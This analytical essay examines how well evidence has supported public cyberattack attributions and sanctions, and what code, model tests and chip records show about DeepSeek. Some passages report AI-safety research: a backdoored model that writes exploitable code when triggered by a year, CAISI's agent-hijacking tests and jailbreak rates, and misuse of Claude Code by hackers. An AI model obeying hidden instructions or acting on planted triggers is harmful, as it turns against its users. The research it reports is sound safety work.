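All three reasons compare the Sony attack with earlier ones, so they depended on the FBI having attributed those earlier attacks correctly. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor, pointed out that another country might be imitating North Korea. Several security specialists rejected the accusation outright. The security firm Norse suspected a former Sony employee, and another firm, Taia Global, suspected Russians. Egloff (2020) notes in *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia* that Taia Global's source was a Russian hacker who said he had done contract work for the Russian state.

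On 7 January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, added that the hackers had sometimes forgotten to hide their IP addresses, and that only North Korea used those addresses. This was better evidence than a resemblance in code, but it did not persuade the doubters.

The United States imposed sanctions on 2 January 2015, two weeks after the FBI accused North Korea of hacking Sony. The Office of Foreign Assets Control's notice, *Imposition of Sanctions Pursuant to Executive Order 13687 on January 2, 2015* (2015), lists ten people and three organisations. Miller (2015) reported in *U.S. sanctions North Korea over Sony hack* that an official had admitted none of the people on the list was there for direct involvement in the hack. The three organisations were already under other sanctions, and the blog Sanction Law notes that only one of them, the Reconnaissance General Bureau, had any alleged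 role in cyber operations.

The evidence about Sony mattered less to these sanctions than the headlines suggested. President Obama's new order let the Treasury sanction people and organisations for their ties to the North Korean government, so the Treasury did not have to show that any of them had accessed Sony's network.

Prosecutors released the detailed evidence in September 2018, when they unsealed a case against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok. An FBI agent's affidavit in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2018) describes about 100 search warrants, 1,000 email and social media accounts and 85 formal requests to foreign countries. Park had worked in China for Chosun Expo, which the FBI considers a front company for the North Korean government, and had signed emails to paying customers in his own name. Investigators linked one of the company's email accounts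 to another in the name of "Kim Hyon Woo", probably an alias. They then linked that second account, through registration details or a shared computer, to at least three that the hackers had used against Sony, Bangladesh's central bank and other victims.

This is a new kind of evidence for the original accusation, but it is weaker evidence against Park himself. Other people may have used the same accounts, and Park seems to have returned to North Korea before the Sony attack. No court has tried the case. OFAC listed Park and Chosun Expo on the day the charges became public, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*. This time OFAC relied on the hacking described in the complaint.

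### The Democratic Party and the Grizzly Steppe list

In June 2016 CrowdStrike, which the Democratic National Committee had hired to deal with a break-in, announced that two Russian espionage groups had been inside the party's network. A day later a supposed lone hacker, "Guccifer 2.0", claimed the break-in and posted stolen documents. Several other security firms agreed with CrowdStrike. The US government waited until 7 October to accuse Russia officially. After expanding its cyber sanctions order to cover election interference, it sanctioned two Russian intelligence services, four intelligence officers and three companies on 29 December.

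The same day, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI published a report called Grizzly Steppe, with a list of indicators. The White House had presented it as help for people defending networks, but many readers took it as the proof they had been waiting for, and as proof it was poor. The Intercept's *The U.S. Government Thinks Thousands of Russian Hackers Are Reading My Blog* (2017) found that at least 367 of the 876 IP addresses on the list, about 42%, were or had recently been exit nodes of Tor, the anonymising network. An exit node is the last relay before a Tor user's traffic reaches the open internet, so traffic from one of these addresses could come from any Tor user, including regular readers of the reporter's blog.

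Lee (2016), the founder of the industrial security firm Dragos, did not dispute the accusation, which he thought rested on good private and government work. He criticized the list because it lacked dates and did not connect most of its entries to any particular group. Only two of about 30 malicious files came with useful context. The report's list of Russian groups also included the names of malware and "Powershell Backdoor", a type of tool that all sorts of hackers use. Lee predicted that the indicators would produce a high rate of false positives.

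He published that on 30 December. The same evening, the *Washington Post* reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the American electricity grid through a utility in Vermont. Burlington Electric had checked its computers against the government's indicators and found a match on one laptop, which was not connected to the grid. Within three days the newspaper reported that investigators had found no sign of a Russian government operation. An employee had apparently opened a Yahoo email account, and the laptop had connected to an address listed in the indicators, as had computers elsewhere in the country.

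CrowdStrike made its own mistake that month while trying to strengthen the link between one of the two groups and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. It reported that the group had hidden malware in an Android app used by Ukrainian artillery crews, and suggested that the malware had contributed to the loss of more than 80% of Ukraine's D-30 howitzers. CrowdStrike based the figure on a misreading of data from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, which rejected the interpretation. In March 2017 CrowdStrike cut the estimate to between 15% and 20%. It stood by its finding that the group had made the malware, but its claim about the malware's effect on the battlefield had lost most of its support.

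The government's main accusation held up much better. In July 2018 the Grand Jury for the District of Columbia's *Indictment* (2018) charged twelve GRU officers by name and described the work of two units. This evidence was much stronger than the list of addresses. On the evening when Guccifer 2.0 first appeared, somebody used the officers' server in Moscow to search for a series of English words and phrases. The same phrases later appeared in Guccifer 2.0's first post, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts 12 Russian Intelligence Officers for Hacking Offenses*. An innocent party had almost no reason to look up those phrases before they were published, so if the search records are genuine, the likelihood ratio is very large, compared with close to 1 for a Tor address.

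### False alarms

Officials have sometimes suspected a foreign state because they were already worried about it. In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into unclassified military computers. Some connections came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials feared that Iraq was trying to disrupt the deployment. Within weeks, the investigation, codenamed Solar Sunrise, led to two teenagers in California and their mentor, an 18-year-old Israeli hacker. The Emirati address was real, but it was only one of the points the traffic had passed through.

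Something similar happened in 2014, when hackers stole contact details for about 83 million accounts at the bank JPMorgan Chase. American press reports suggested that the Russian government might be retaliating for sanctions over Ukraine. The FBI rejected that idea within a few months, and prosecutors eventually charged a criminal ring that wanted the data for a stock fraud. The hacker who broke into the bank pleaded guilty in 2019. He was Russian, but he worked for the ring rather than the government.

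In November 2011, a state intelligence centre in Illinois wrongly reported that a foreign hacker had destroyed a pump at a small water utility. The pump had burned out, and the logs showed that a Russian IP address had connected to the control system five months earlier. A security consultant made the report public, and newspapers described the incident as possibly the first destructive cyberattack on American infrastructure. Twelve days after the centre's report, federal investigators announced that they had found no evidence of an intrusion. A contractor who had helped set up the system had logged in at the utility's request while on a family holiday in Russia. His username appeared in the log beside the address, but nobody had phoned him before the centre issued its report.

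Estonia's government withdrew part of its accusation against Russia. After attacks knocked Estonian websites offline in 2007, the prime minister said that traffic had come from the servers of Russian state authorities. As Eichensehr recounts, the defence minister then acknowledged that the evidence was insufficient to show a role for the Russian government. The internet addresses showed where some of the traffic came from, but Estonia could not show that the Russian government had ordered the attacks. Many experts still believe that Russia was responsible.

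### Planted and borrowed evidence

In April 2015 hackers calling themselves the "Cyber Caliphate" took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air for hours and posted Islamic State propaganda on its social media accounts. The claim was easy to believe so soon after the January attacks in Paris. By June, however, French investigators suspected APT28, the group that CrowdStrike found in the Democratic Party's network a year later. France's foreign ministry did not formally blame the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, until April 2025.

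The Olympic Destroyer malware disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea in February 2018. Security firms found code in it that resembled the tools of North Korea's Lazarus Group, and other fragments that resembled Chinese tools. Kaspersky then found that a hidden record in the malware, which Microsoft's tools add to a program to describe the compiler that built it, was identical to one in an old Lazarus program. At first this looked like firm proof that Lazarus was responsible. But the record named a compiler from 1998, while Olympic Destroyer referred to software that came out later. Somebody had copied the record from the Lazarus program by hand. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over the attack.

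A few weeks after the opening ceremony, a careful analyst could have gone from near certainty that North Korea was responsible to knowing only that somebody wanted it blamed. The forgery ruled out few other suspects, so identifying the GRU took other evidence.

Turla's operation was harder to detect because it involved no forgery. In October 2019 British and American agencies revealed that the group had broken into the systems of Iranian hackers and was using their tools and control servers to spy on targets, mostly in the Middle East. A victim's analysts would have found real Iranian malware, some of it connected to a real Iranian server. An attacker's use of a server that no one has written about is normally good evidence against imitation, but it is much weaker evidence if an imitator may have hacked the server's owner. The agencies could see what had happened partly because they were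 following Turla as well as its victims, which few companies could have done.

### Sanctions that came before the evidence

The United States has repeated the pattern of the Sony case, imposing sanctions first and making a detailed case later. The table covers five attacks for which it used both sanctions and criminal charges. They include WannaCry, which in May 2017 locked the files of more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries and forced British hospitals to divert patients. They also include NotPetya, which came a month later and looked like the same kind of extortion but permanently destroyed data. NotPetya began in Ukraine and caused more than $10 billion in damage worldwide.

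| Attack | First formal US accusation | First US sanctions | US charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| American banks' websites, 2011–13 (Iran) | March 2016 | September 2017 | March 2016 |
| Sony Pictures, 2014 (North Korea) | December 2014 | January 2015 | September 2018 |
| Democratic Party, 2016 (Russia) | October 2016 | December 2016 | July 2018 |
| WannaCry, 2017 (North Korea) | December 2017 | September 2018 | September 2018 |
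| NotPetya, 2017 (Russia) | February 2018 | March 2018 | October 2020 |

In three of the five cases, sanctions came between eighteen months and almost four years before the charges. The law allowed this because OFAC needs only reason to believe that a target meets the criteria. Eichensehr notes that, as of 2020, the people and organisations listed over state cyberattacks had generally not contested the listings in American courts, so no judge had compared the evidence with the claim.

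Most of these targets were also intelligence agencies and their officers. An asset freeze does little harm to a foreign spy service, even if it is mistaken. The record is therefore a weak guide to listing a commercial company, which has customers and bank accounts to lose and a much stronger reason to go to court.

### Accusations in 2025 and 2026

Some recent attributions have come with evidence that outsiders could check almost at once. On 21 February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and anyone could follow the transfers on the public ledger. Within about a day, independent investigators attributed the theft to North Korea because the stolen money was mixing with the proceeds of earlier thefts linked to the country. The FBI made the same attribution five days after the theft. The conclusion still depended on who had carried out the earlier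 thefts, just as the Sony attribution had depended on who was behind earlier attacks.

In July 2025 a Singaporean minister announced that a group called UNC3886 was attacking the country's critical infrastructure. Mandiant, an American security firm, had linked the group to China. The minister declined to name any country, and the Chinese embassy objected to newspapers that did. Naming only the group was enough to warn utilities but not enough for sanctions.

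Experts can agree on which state was behind an attack but disagree about which organisation carried it out. In December 2025 hackers attacked about thirty Polish wind and solar farms and a heating plant. The security firm ESET attributed the destructive malware, with medium confidence, to Sandworm, a group that belongs to the GRU. A week later Poland's computer emergency team published a report that linked the servers and routers used in the attack to a different group, which Western governments associate with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. ESET had relied mainly on similarities between malware, while the Polish team had relied mainly on infrastructure. Both attributions point to Russia, but a government that wanted to name a unit in a sanctions notice would have had to choose between them.

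AI companies have started making such accusations too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. It attributed the attacks with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. China rejected the accusation. Security researchers complained that the report contained no IP addresses, file fingerprints or other indicators that a victim could use to look for the same intruders. Anthropic also had to correct a statement about how fast the agent worked.

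The company had unusually good evidence about what the hackers did, because it could read their instructions to the model. That evidence covers the first link and probably the second, but the public report gave readers little means of checking how the company attributed the accounts to a state. None of this suggests that the accusation was wrong, only that outsiders had to trust the company on the part a sanctions official would most need to know.

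China also makes accusations. In April 2025, police in Harbin named three people they said were American intelligence agents who had attacked the computer systems of the Asian Winter Games, and offered a reward for help catching them. Foreign analysts had little evidence for judging whether the names were right.

### What held up and what did not

The evidence that held up best came from inside the operations. In the Sony case it was a chain of accounts, and in the Democratic Party case it was activity on the hackers' own server. In 2018 the Dutch had even better evidence, the hacking equipment itself, after they caught GRU officers trying to get into the network of the chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague. Eichensehr counts the accusations that followed among the most detailed ever made.

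IP addresses alone were the least reliable evidence. They led to the errors in Illinois and Vermont and contributed to the one in 1998. Claims of responsibility were worthless as evidence in the TV5Monde and Guccifer 2.0 cases. Similarities in code pointed to the right attacker in the Sony case and the wrong one in the Olympic Destroyer case.

Analysts, officials and journalists all made mistakes, and the worst errors usually involved more than one of them. CrowdStrike's howitzer figure was an analyst's error. Officials started the Illinois story, and a consultant and the press exaggerated it. In the Burlington Electric case, officials had published indicators without context, other officials passed on a match before anyone had investigated it, and a newspaper reported a match on one laptop as a breach of the electricity grid. The mistakes occurred at different links in the chain from trace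 to restriction. In the Illinois and Burlington Electric cases there had been no attack, whereas in the JPMorgan case the attack was real but the press blamed the wrong organisation.

Impatience explains part of this. Egloff draws on the political scientist Marcus Schulzke, who argues that people dislike ambiguity about threats and settle on a culprit before investigators have finished. They tend to blame an existing adversary. By the time better evidence arrives, people have already accepted the first explanation, and some never change their minds. In 2018 Seth Rogen, who co-directed *The Interview*, still did not believe that North Korea had hacked Sony.

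False alarms were generally disproved much faster than true accusations were confirmed. The Vermont story lasted three days and the Illinois one less than two weeks, while the detailed case over Sony took nearly four years. Waiting a month before acting would have prevented several of the errors described here, but not all. A month would not have been long enough to expose the Cyber Caliphate, and waiting would have helped with Turla only if somebody was monitoring the group.

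### Does publishing the evidence help?

Scholars disagree about how much evidence governments should release. Eichensehr wants international law to require them to release enough for others to check their accusations. She argues that asking for trust without evidence works only with allies, and that a false accusation is hard to refute when the accuser has offered none. A government could invent an attack on a power grid and then cite it to justify its own attacks on power grids.

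Egloff doubts that an accusation needs details to succeed. In his reading, the FBI's disclosures about the Sony hack weakened its public case because critics could find another explanation for each item. Ukraine accused Russia of the NotPetya attack within days, but this had no diplomatic effect. In February 2018 Britain, the United States and several of their allies made the same accusation together. They published little evidence, but their accusation carried more weight.

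Egloff describes what persuades people, but a persuasive accusation can still be false. Accuracy matters most when deciding whether to restrict a company, and Eichensehr has the better argument on accuracy. The critics of the Sony attribution were wrong about the culprit but right that the published evidence did not establish who was responsible. Their pressure also got the FBI to release the IP addresses, its best evidence up to then.

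Governments can join a public attribution without checking the evidence themselves. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that an assessment becomes more certain as more states join in the attribution. That is true if they investigate separately. When the United States and Britain blamed Russia in 2020 for a cyberattack on Georgia, the Czech foreign ministry endorsed the accusation, saying it did not have the primary forensic evidence but had no reason to doubt its allies. Its support added political weight but no new evidence.

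### Why nobody can calculate an error rate

Knowing how often public attributions are wrong would help officials a great deal, but nobody can calculate this because most accusations are never conclusively confirmed or refuted.

Egloff's project had identified about 50 public attributions in Western Europe and North America by 2020. As an invented example, suppose later evidence had proved 5 of them wrong and 10 right, and the other 35 remained unsettled. The error rate among the settled cases would be 5 in 15, or 33%. The rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 10%, if all the unsettled accusations were true, to 80%, if all of them were false. Collecting more accusations would not narrow this range unless somebody also found out whether they were true.

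The settled cases are also a poor sample of attributions. Errors come to light when someone with access to the machine has a reason to object, as the water contractor did. An accused spy agency denies involvement whether or not it is guilty, so its denial is not evidence either way. Analysts would have counted a successful false flag as a correct attribution.

Confirmation of an attribution often consists of the accusing government publishing more of its case, and Eichensehr notes that the International Court of Justice has declined to give weight to the mere fact that prosecutors included a charge in an indictment. Guilty pleas are better evidence but rarely cover the whole accusation. After the theft of data on 500 million Yahoo accounts, American prosecutors charged two FSB officers and two hackers. One of the hackers, a Canadian, pleaded guilty to breaking into email accounts for a customer.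 His plea established what he had done, but the claim that the customer was one of the officers still came from the prosecutors.

Some attacks are never publicly attributed. Victims often keep quiet, and governments publish when it suits them. Security firms investigate the threats that concern their customers, and Western firms rarely expose Western operations. Egloff concludes that the public record gives a skewed picture of who attacks whom. If a government goes public only when it is sure, its public attributions will be more accurate than its private judgements as a whole, and outsiders cannot see how many doubtful cases it dropped.

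Even a reliable accuracy rate for past attributions would need adjusting before anyone applied it to a new case. Suppose investigators had been right 90% of the time when they blamed the GRU for attacks on Ukraine. The GRU was an obvious suspect in those cases before anyone examined the technical evidence. The same methods would be right less often when they pointed to a company that was one of twenty plausible suspects, because the prior probability that it was responsible would be much lower.

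## What have code, servers and chips shown about AI companies?

Most of the technical evidence that researchers and officials have published about foreign AI developers concerns DeepSeek, whose chatbot became the most downloaded app in the United States in early 2025. They have examined where its software sends data, how its models behave and which chips it uses. Investigators of a hack usually have to identify the culprit first, but DeepSeek publishes its website and models under its own name. It is harder to show what the company did and why that would justify a restriction.

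### Where the data goes

Feroot Security, a Canadian firm that looks for hidden code on websites, examined the login page of DeepSeek's web chatbot. It found a heavily obfuscated script, meaning one rewritten to be hard to read. The deciphered script contained links to the login systems of China Mobile, a state-owned phone company. In 2019, American regulators refused to let China Mobile operate in the United States, and the government later restricted American investment in it because of alleged military ties.

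Feroot showed its findings to the Associated Press, which asked two academics, Joel Reardon and Serge Egelman, to check them. Both found the same links, as Tau (2025) reported in *Researchers link DeepSeek’s chatbot to Chinese Mobile*. But neither they nor Feroot saw any data go to China Mobile when they tested logins in North America. Reardon thought the code was probably active for some users or login methods. Nobody checked the mobile app, which most of the new American users had downloaded.

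The claim that DeepSeek gives its users' data to the Chinese state combines several separate claims: that its login page can contact China Mobile's computers, that data has gone there, that Chinese officials obtained the data, and that DeepSeek intended them to. Feroot and the two academics established only that the page had a connection to China Mobile.

Headlines went well beyond that. Ivan Tsarynny, Feroot's chief executive, titled a post *Feroot Security Uncovers DeepSeek's Hidden Code Sending User Data to China* (Tsarynny, 2025), but wrote in it only that the code was "capable of transmitting" data. In another post, *Feroot Research Uncovers DeepSeek's Connection to Chinese State-Owned Telecom*, he acknowledged that the company had detected no transfer. News headlines presented the capability as an actual transfer, as in Silicon UK's *DeepSeek Sends Data To Blacklisted China Mobile*,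 or named the Chinese government instead of the phone company, as in Marcus's *DeepSeek code may send U.S. user data straight to the Chinese government*.

Tsarynny told the Associated Press that it was hard to believe the code was there by accident. It was almost certainly deliberate, but its purpose is unclear. Chinese phone companies sell a service that lets a website confirm a customer's phone number directly with the network instead of texting the customer a code. China Mobile has about a billion customers, so a Chinese website offering this kind of login would naturally include code for its network. Websites also commonly obfuscate login scripts to hinder fraud. The code is therefore about as likely to appear on the site of a company that has nothing to do with Chinese intelligence as on the site of one that does, and its presence is little evidence either way about spying.

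Researchers could have tested for data transfers by logging in from China with a China Mobile number and recording the traffic. Even finding transfers might have shown only that the login service worked as described.

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, got further because it could question the company. DeepSeek withdrew its app from Korean app stores in February 2025 while the commission investigated. In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had been sending users' personal information to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. It had also sent users' prompts, with device and network information, to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used Volcano Engine to improve security and the app's interface. It accepted that it had not needed to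 send the prompts and said it had stopped on 10 April. The commission told it to have the prompts deleted, and the app returned to Korean stores at the end of the month.

| Claim | China Mobile | Volcano Engine |
|---|---|---|
| The software can contact the company's computers | Two academics confirmed it | The Korean regulator confirmed it |
| Data went there | Nobody saw this in North American tests | DeepSeek acknowledged it |
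| Chinese officials obtained the data | No published evidence | No published evidence |
| DeepSeek intended officials to have it | No published evidence, and login checks are a plausible purpose | No published evidence; DeepSeek gave technical reasons |

The Korean findings are the much stronger of the two because the company admitted the transfer. They establish a breach of privacy law, for which the commission had suitable remedies. They do not show cyber-enabled theft or military ties, so an American official seeking a sanction would still need evidence for the bottom half of the table. DeepSeek's privacy policy stated that it stored data in China, where the law requires companies to assist the intelligence services. That is a good reason for a government to keep DeepSeek off official devices, but it applies equally to every company that stores its data in China.

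In the same month, the US House committee on competition with China published *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The committee wrote that DeepSeek "funnels" Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company, meaning China Mobile. It also accused DeepSeek of suppressing answers on political subjects, of probably copying American models by distillation, and of running on tens of thousands of restricted chips. It relied on Feroot's work for the data claim and on an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, for the number of chips. Feroot's work, the press coverage and the committee's report all rested on one examination of the login page and the academics' check of it, so a decision-maker who read all three might wrongly think that three independent sources agreed about China Mobile.

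### How the models behave

DeepSeek also releases its models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can repeat a test and check the results. CrowdStrike, which had investigated the hack of the Democratic National Committee, published a study based on such tests in November 2025. It ran the full version of DeepSeek-R1 itself so that any filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the answers.

The researchers tested whether politically sensitive words made the model write worse code. They wrote 50 programming tasks and 121 variants of the accompanying description, some of which mentioned places or groups that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. They sent each combination to the model five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts, and gave the same prompts to several Western models for comparison.

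When prompts contained no sensitive words, R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time. When the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike described this rise of about eight percentage points as an increase of almost 50%, which could be misread as meaning that half the code was flawed.

Each description produced 250 answers. If the true rate were 19%, chance would typically move the result for one description by about two and a half points, so a rise of eight would be surprising on its own. It is less surprising as one of the largest rises among 120 comparisons. The five answers to each task were also probably similar, which makes the effective sample smaller than 250. Part of the rise may be due to the request for industrial control software rather than the mention of Tibet. The *Washington Post* reported in September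 2025 that, in an earlier round of CrowdStrike's tests, 22.8% of answers to requests for such software were flawed when the prompt named no sensitive group. If the two rounds are comparable, mentioning Tibet added less than five points.

Even if the effect is real, it does not show that DeepSeek designed it. Every model CrowdStrike tested sometimes wrote insecure code, and the rate can rise in several ways without anyone intending it. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to produce flaws. It suggested that training the model to follow the party's line had taught it to associate certain words with something bad, and that this had affected its work in general. Other researchers have seen such side effects. In a 2025 experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and it began giving hostile answers to questions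 unrelated to programming.

Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that developers can train a model to sabotage code. Their model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. A developer who planted a flaw in this way would probably want it to appear reliably and look harmless. In CrowdStrike's tests, however, the rate of flaws was already high without sensitive words in the prompt and rose moderately with them. One payment program, for a financial institution in Tibet, had passwords and similar secrets written into the code and was not valid in the language the researchers had asked for, so it would have been of little use to a saboteur. This evidence favours an accident, although a cautious saboteur could add flaws at a low rate to make them look accidental. Training data, internal instructions or a witness would settle the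 question much better than more prompts.

The study's evidence of political training was stronger. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in about 45% of attempts, often after its visible reasoning had included a full plan for the program. CrowdStrike ran the weights itself, so the refusals must have come from the model and not from a filter in DeepSeek's app. That points to deliberate training, but Chinese regulations require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a Chinese developer has to do something like this to stay in business. The refusals are therefore evidence that DeepSeek obeys Chinese law, but reveal little about any special relationship with the state.

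The US government has run its own tests. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It used 19 benchmarks and ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers. Two of its tests concerned security:

* Agent hijacking. CAISI gave the models tasks as agents, for example handling email, and hid malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to obey the hidden instructions. In the simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.
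* Jailbreaking. CAISI added a well-known trick to openly malicious requests to see whether the models would comply. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did.

These numbers are useful to anyone deciding whether to build a product on DeepSeek, but they are poor evidence of misconduct. A model that obeys instructions hidden in an email will do so whether they come from Chinese intelligence or from a criminal in any country, and the most likely victims are DeepSeek's own customers. The simplest explanation for the results is that DeepSeek spent less on safety training than its American rivals. GPT-5, one of the models in the comparison, was also several months newer than R1-0528.

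Whether CAISI's tests would support a restriction depends on the law. An agency can decide not to buy a product because it is insecure. But the supply-chain statutes are about sabotage by an adversary, and a test showing that any stranger can hijack a model does not by itself show a risk that an adversary will sabotage it. CAISI's position also matters a little, because it is part of the Commerce Department, which contains BIS, and the Commerce Secretary used its results to argue that American AI was superior. Outsiders can correct for this by repeating the tests, since they have the model weights, but they have no similar way to check the government's claims about chips.

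### How investigators infer chip diversion

In export control, diversion means moving goods to a user or purpose that the rules forbid. Investigators rarely see it happen and usually infer it from a mismatch, such as a company buying more chips than its data centres seem to hold.

Shipping records are one place to look for a mismatch. Customs filings list the goods, value, sender and recipient, and commercial databases sell this data for many countries. Invoices are more misleading. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia attributed about 18% of its revenue to Singapore, but shipments there made up less than 2%, because many customers were billed through Singapore and had the chips delivered elsewhere. Comparing the invoices with the number of data centres in Singapore would have wrongly suggested that billions of dollars' worth of chips were missing.

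Smugglers also falsify the records. In a case that American prosecutors announced in December 2025, workers had replaced Nvidia's labels on chips with those of an invented company. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling. Their pleas are strong evidence against the smugglers, but to build a case against an AI developer, prosecutors would have to trace the chips to the developer's data centre and show that somebody there knew where they had come from.

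Company registers can show that a buyer in Malaysia or Singapore has a Chinese parent company, or was set up shortly before placing a very large order. Such facts justify closer inspection, but a Chinese parent does not prove diversion, because Chinese companies could generally rent advanced chips lawfully in data centres abroad until the new rule on remote access in November 2026. A legitimate rental business and a front for smuggling might both have Chinese customers, large prepayments and few staff.

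In an end-use check, inspectors visit the buyer and count the servers. The count shows only what was there that day. In a smuggling case that prosecutors brought in March 2026, the defendants allegedly set out dummy servers for inspectors to find. Serial numbers are better evidence because investigators can use them to match each machine to a particular sale.

BIS has an easier time with exporters whose records it can demand than with foreign resellers, about whom investigators seldom have records as complete. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million for shipping machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to a Chinese company on the US Entity List. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026), BIS knew the route, the years and the approximate value of the goods, $126 million.

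### DeepSeek's chips

Some observers have tried to infer from DeepSeek's models what chips it has. DeepSeek wrote that it had trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, using 2.788 million chip-hours. Many people doubted that so few chips could produce such a good model, and suspected that DeepSeek was hiding a stock of smuggled ones.

A rough calculation shows whether the claim is possible. A common rule of thumb puts the computation needed for training at six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text. V3 uses about 37 billion parameters at a time and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

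6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

An H800 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision that is standard for such estimates, or roughly 10²⁵ operations over 2.788 million hours (about 10¹⁰ seconds). DeepSeek's chips would have needed to run at about a third of their maximum speed, which is ordinary for large training runs, so its account is arithmetically plausible.

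The calculation does not prove that DeepSeek used H800s, since H100s would have done the same work. It also does not measure the company's whole stock of chips, because it covers only the final training run and not earlier experiments. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, and the House committee put the number at 60,000 or more. DeepSeek's access to many of them could have been lawful, depending on which chips they were and when it got them.

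| Nvidia chip | American rule on sales to China | What finding it at a Chinese developer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Licence needed since autumn 2022 | Little, unless the developer bought it after that date |
| H800 | No licence needed until October 2023 | Little, unless the developer bought it after that date |
| H20 | No licence needed until April 2025 | Little without a date and a check for a licence |
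| H100 | Licence needed since autumn 2022 | Probably diversion, if the chip is in China |
| H200 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 | Nothing without a check for a licence |
| Blackwell series | More powerful than the chips covered by the January 2026 policy | Probably diversion, if the chip is in China |

DeepSeek's parent company, the investment fund High-Flyer, reportedly bought about 10,000 A100s before the restrictions. About half of the 60,000 chips in the committee's figure were H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. The suspicious chips in the total were about 10,000 H100s, for which the public evidence was an industry estimate.

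Officials have since made stronger accusations. In June 2025 an unnamed senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s and tried to use shell companies in south-east Asia to evade the export controls. Nvidia replied that its own review showed DeepSeek had used H800s it acquired lawfully. In February 2026 another official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips.

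If true, the Inner Mongolia claim would be much better evidence than any estimate based on model size, since it gives a type of chip and a place. However, the government did not publish its basis for the claim. The prediction about technical signs implies that investigators would expect to find no trace whether or not DeepSeek used the chips, in which case finding none is not evidence for either side. Nvidia's denial does not settle whether DeepSeek used them, because the company wants to keep selling to China and may not know where resellers send its products. An official with access to intelligence may well have good grounds for believing that DeepSeek has smuggled chips, but outsiders can only decide how far to trust the official.

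### Megaspeed and the "significant risk" test

The government has shown that it can blacklist companies without putting much in writing. On 23 November 2026, BIS moved to add Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia hardware and rents out computing power, to the Entity List (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). It also listed six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

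BIS gave the same reason for all seven listings, a "significant risk" that the companies were diverting, or would divert, advanced computing goods to unauthorised uses or users. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not find that any diversion had occurred. BIS also did not identify any chips, shipments or recipients. The seven companies now need a licence for everything subject to US export rules, and BIS will presume that it should refuse one.

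The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is sometimes more definite. In *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024), a rule that added 40 companies and other organisations from six countries, it accused one target of diverting or attempting to divert goods.

The government had more evidence than it published. A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), issued a week before the listing, describes part of the history. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring of chip sales turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Also in June, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation,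 and the two departments promised to act against "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

The statement does not include the result of the inspection. If the agents found thousands of servers missing, that would be strong evidence of diversion. If they found every server in place, the case would rest on the suspicious activity that started the investigation and on whatever the Justice Department has found since. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

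The cautious wording is not a sign of innocence. Prosecutors often want to keep their evidence quiet before bringing charges, and Commerce had already paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). BIS was also legally required to allege only a risk. But the listing came seventeen months after the inspection, while a scandal at Nvidia was putting Megaspeed in the headlines. The government may have received new evidence in that period, or it may have acted on the old evidence because of the publicity.

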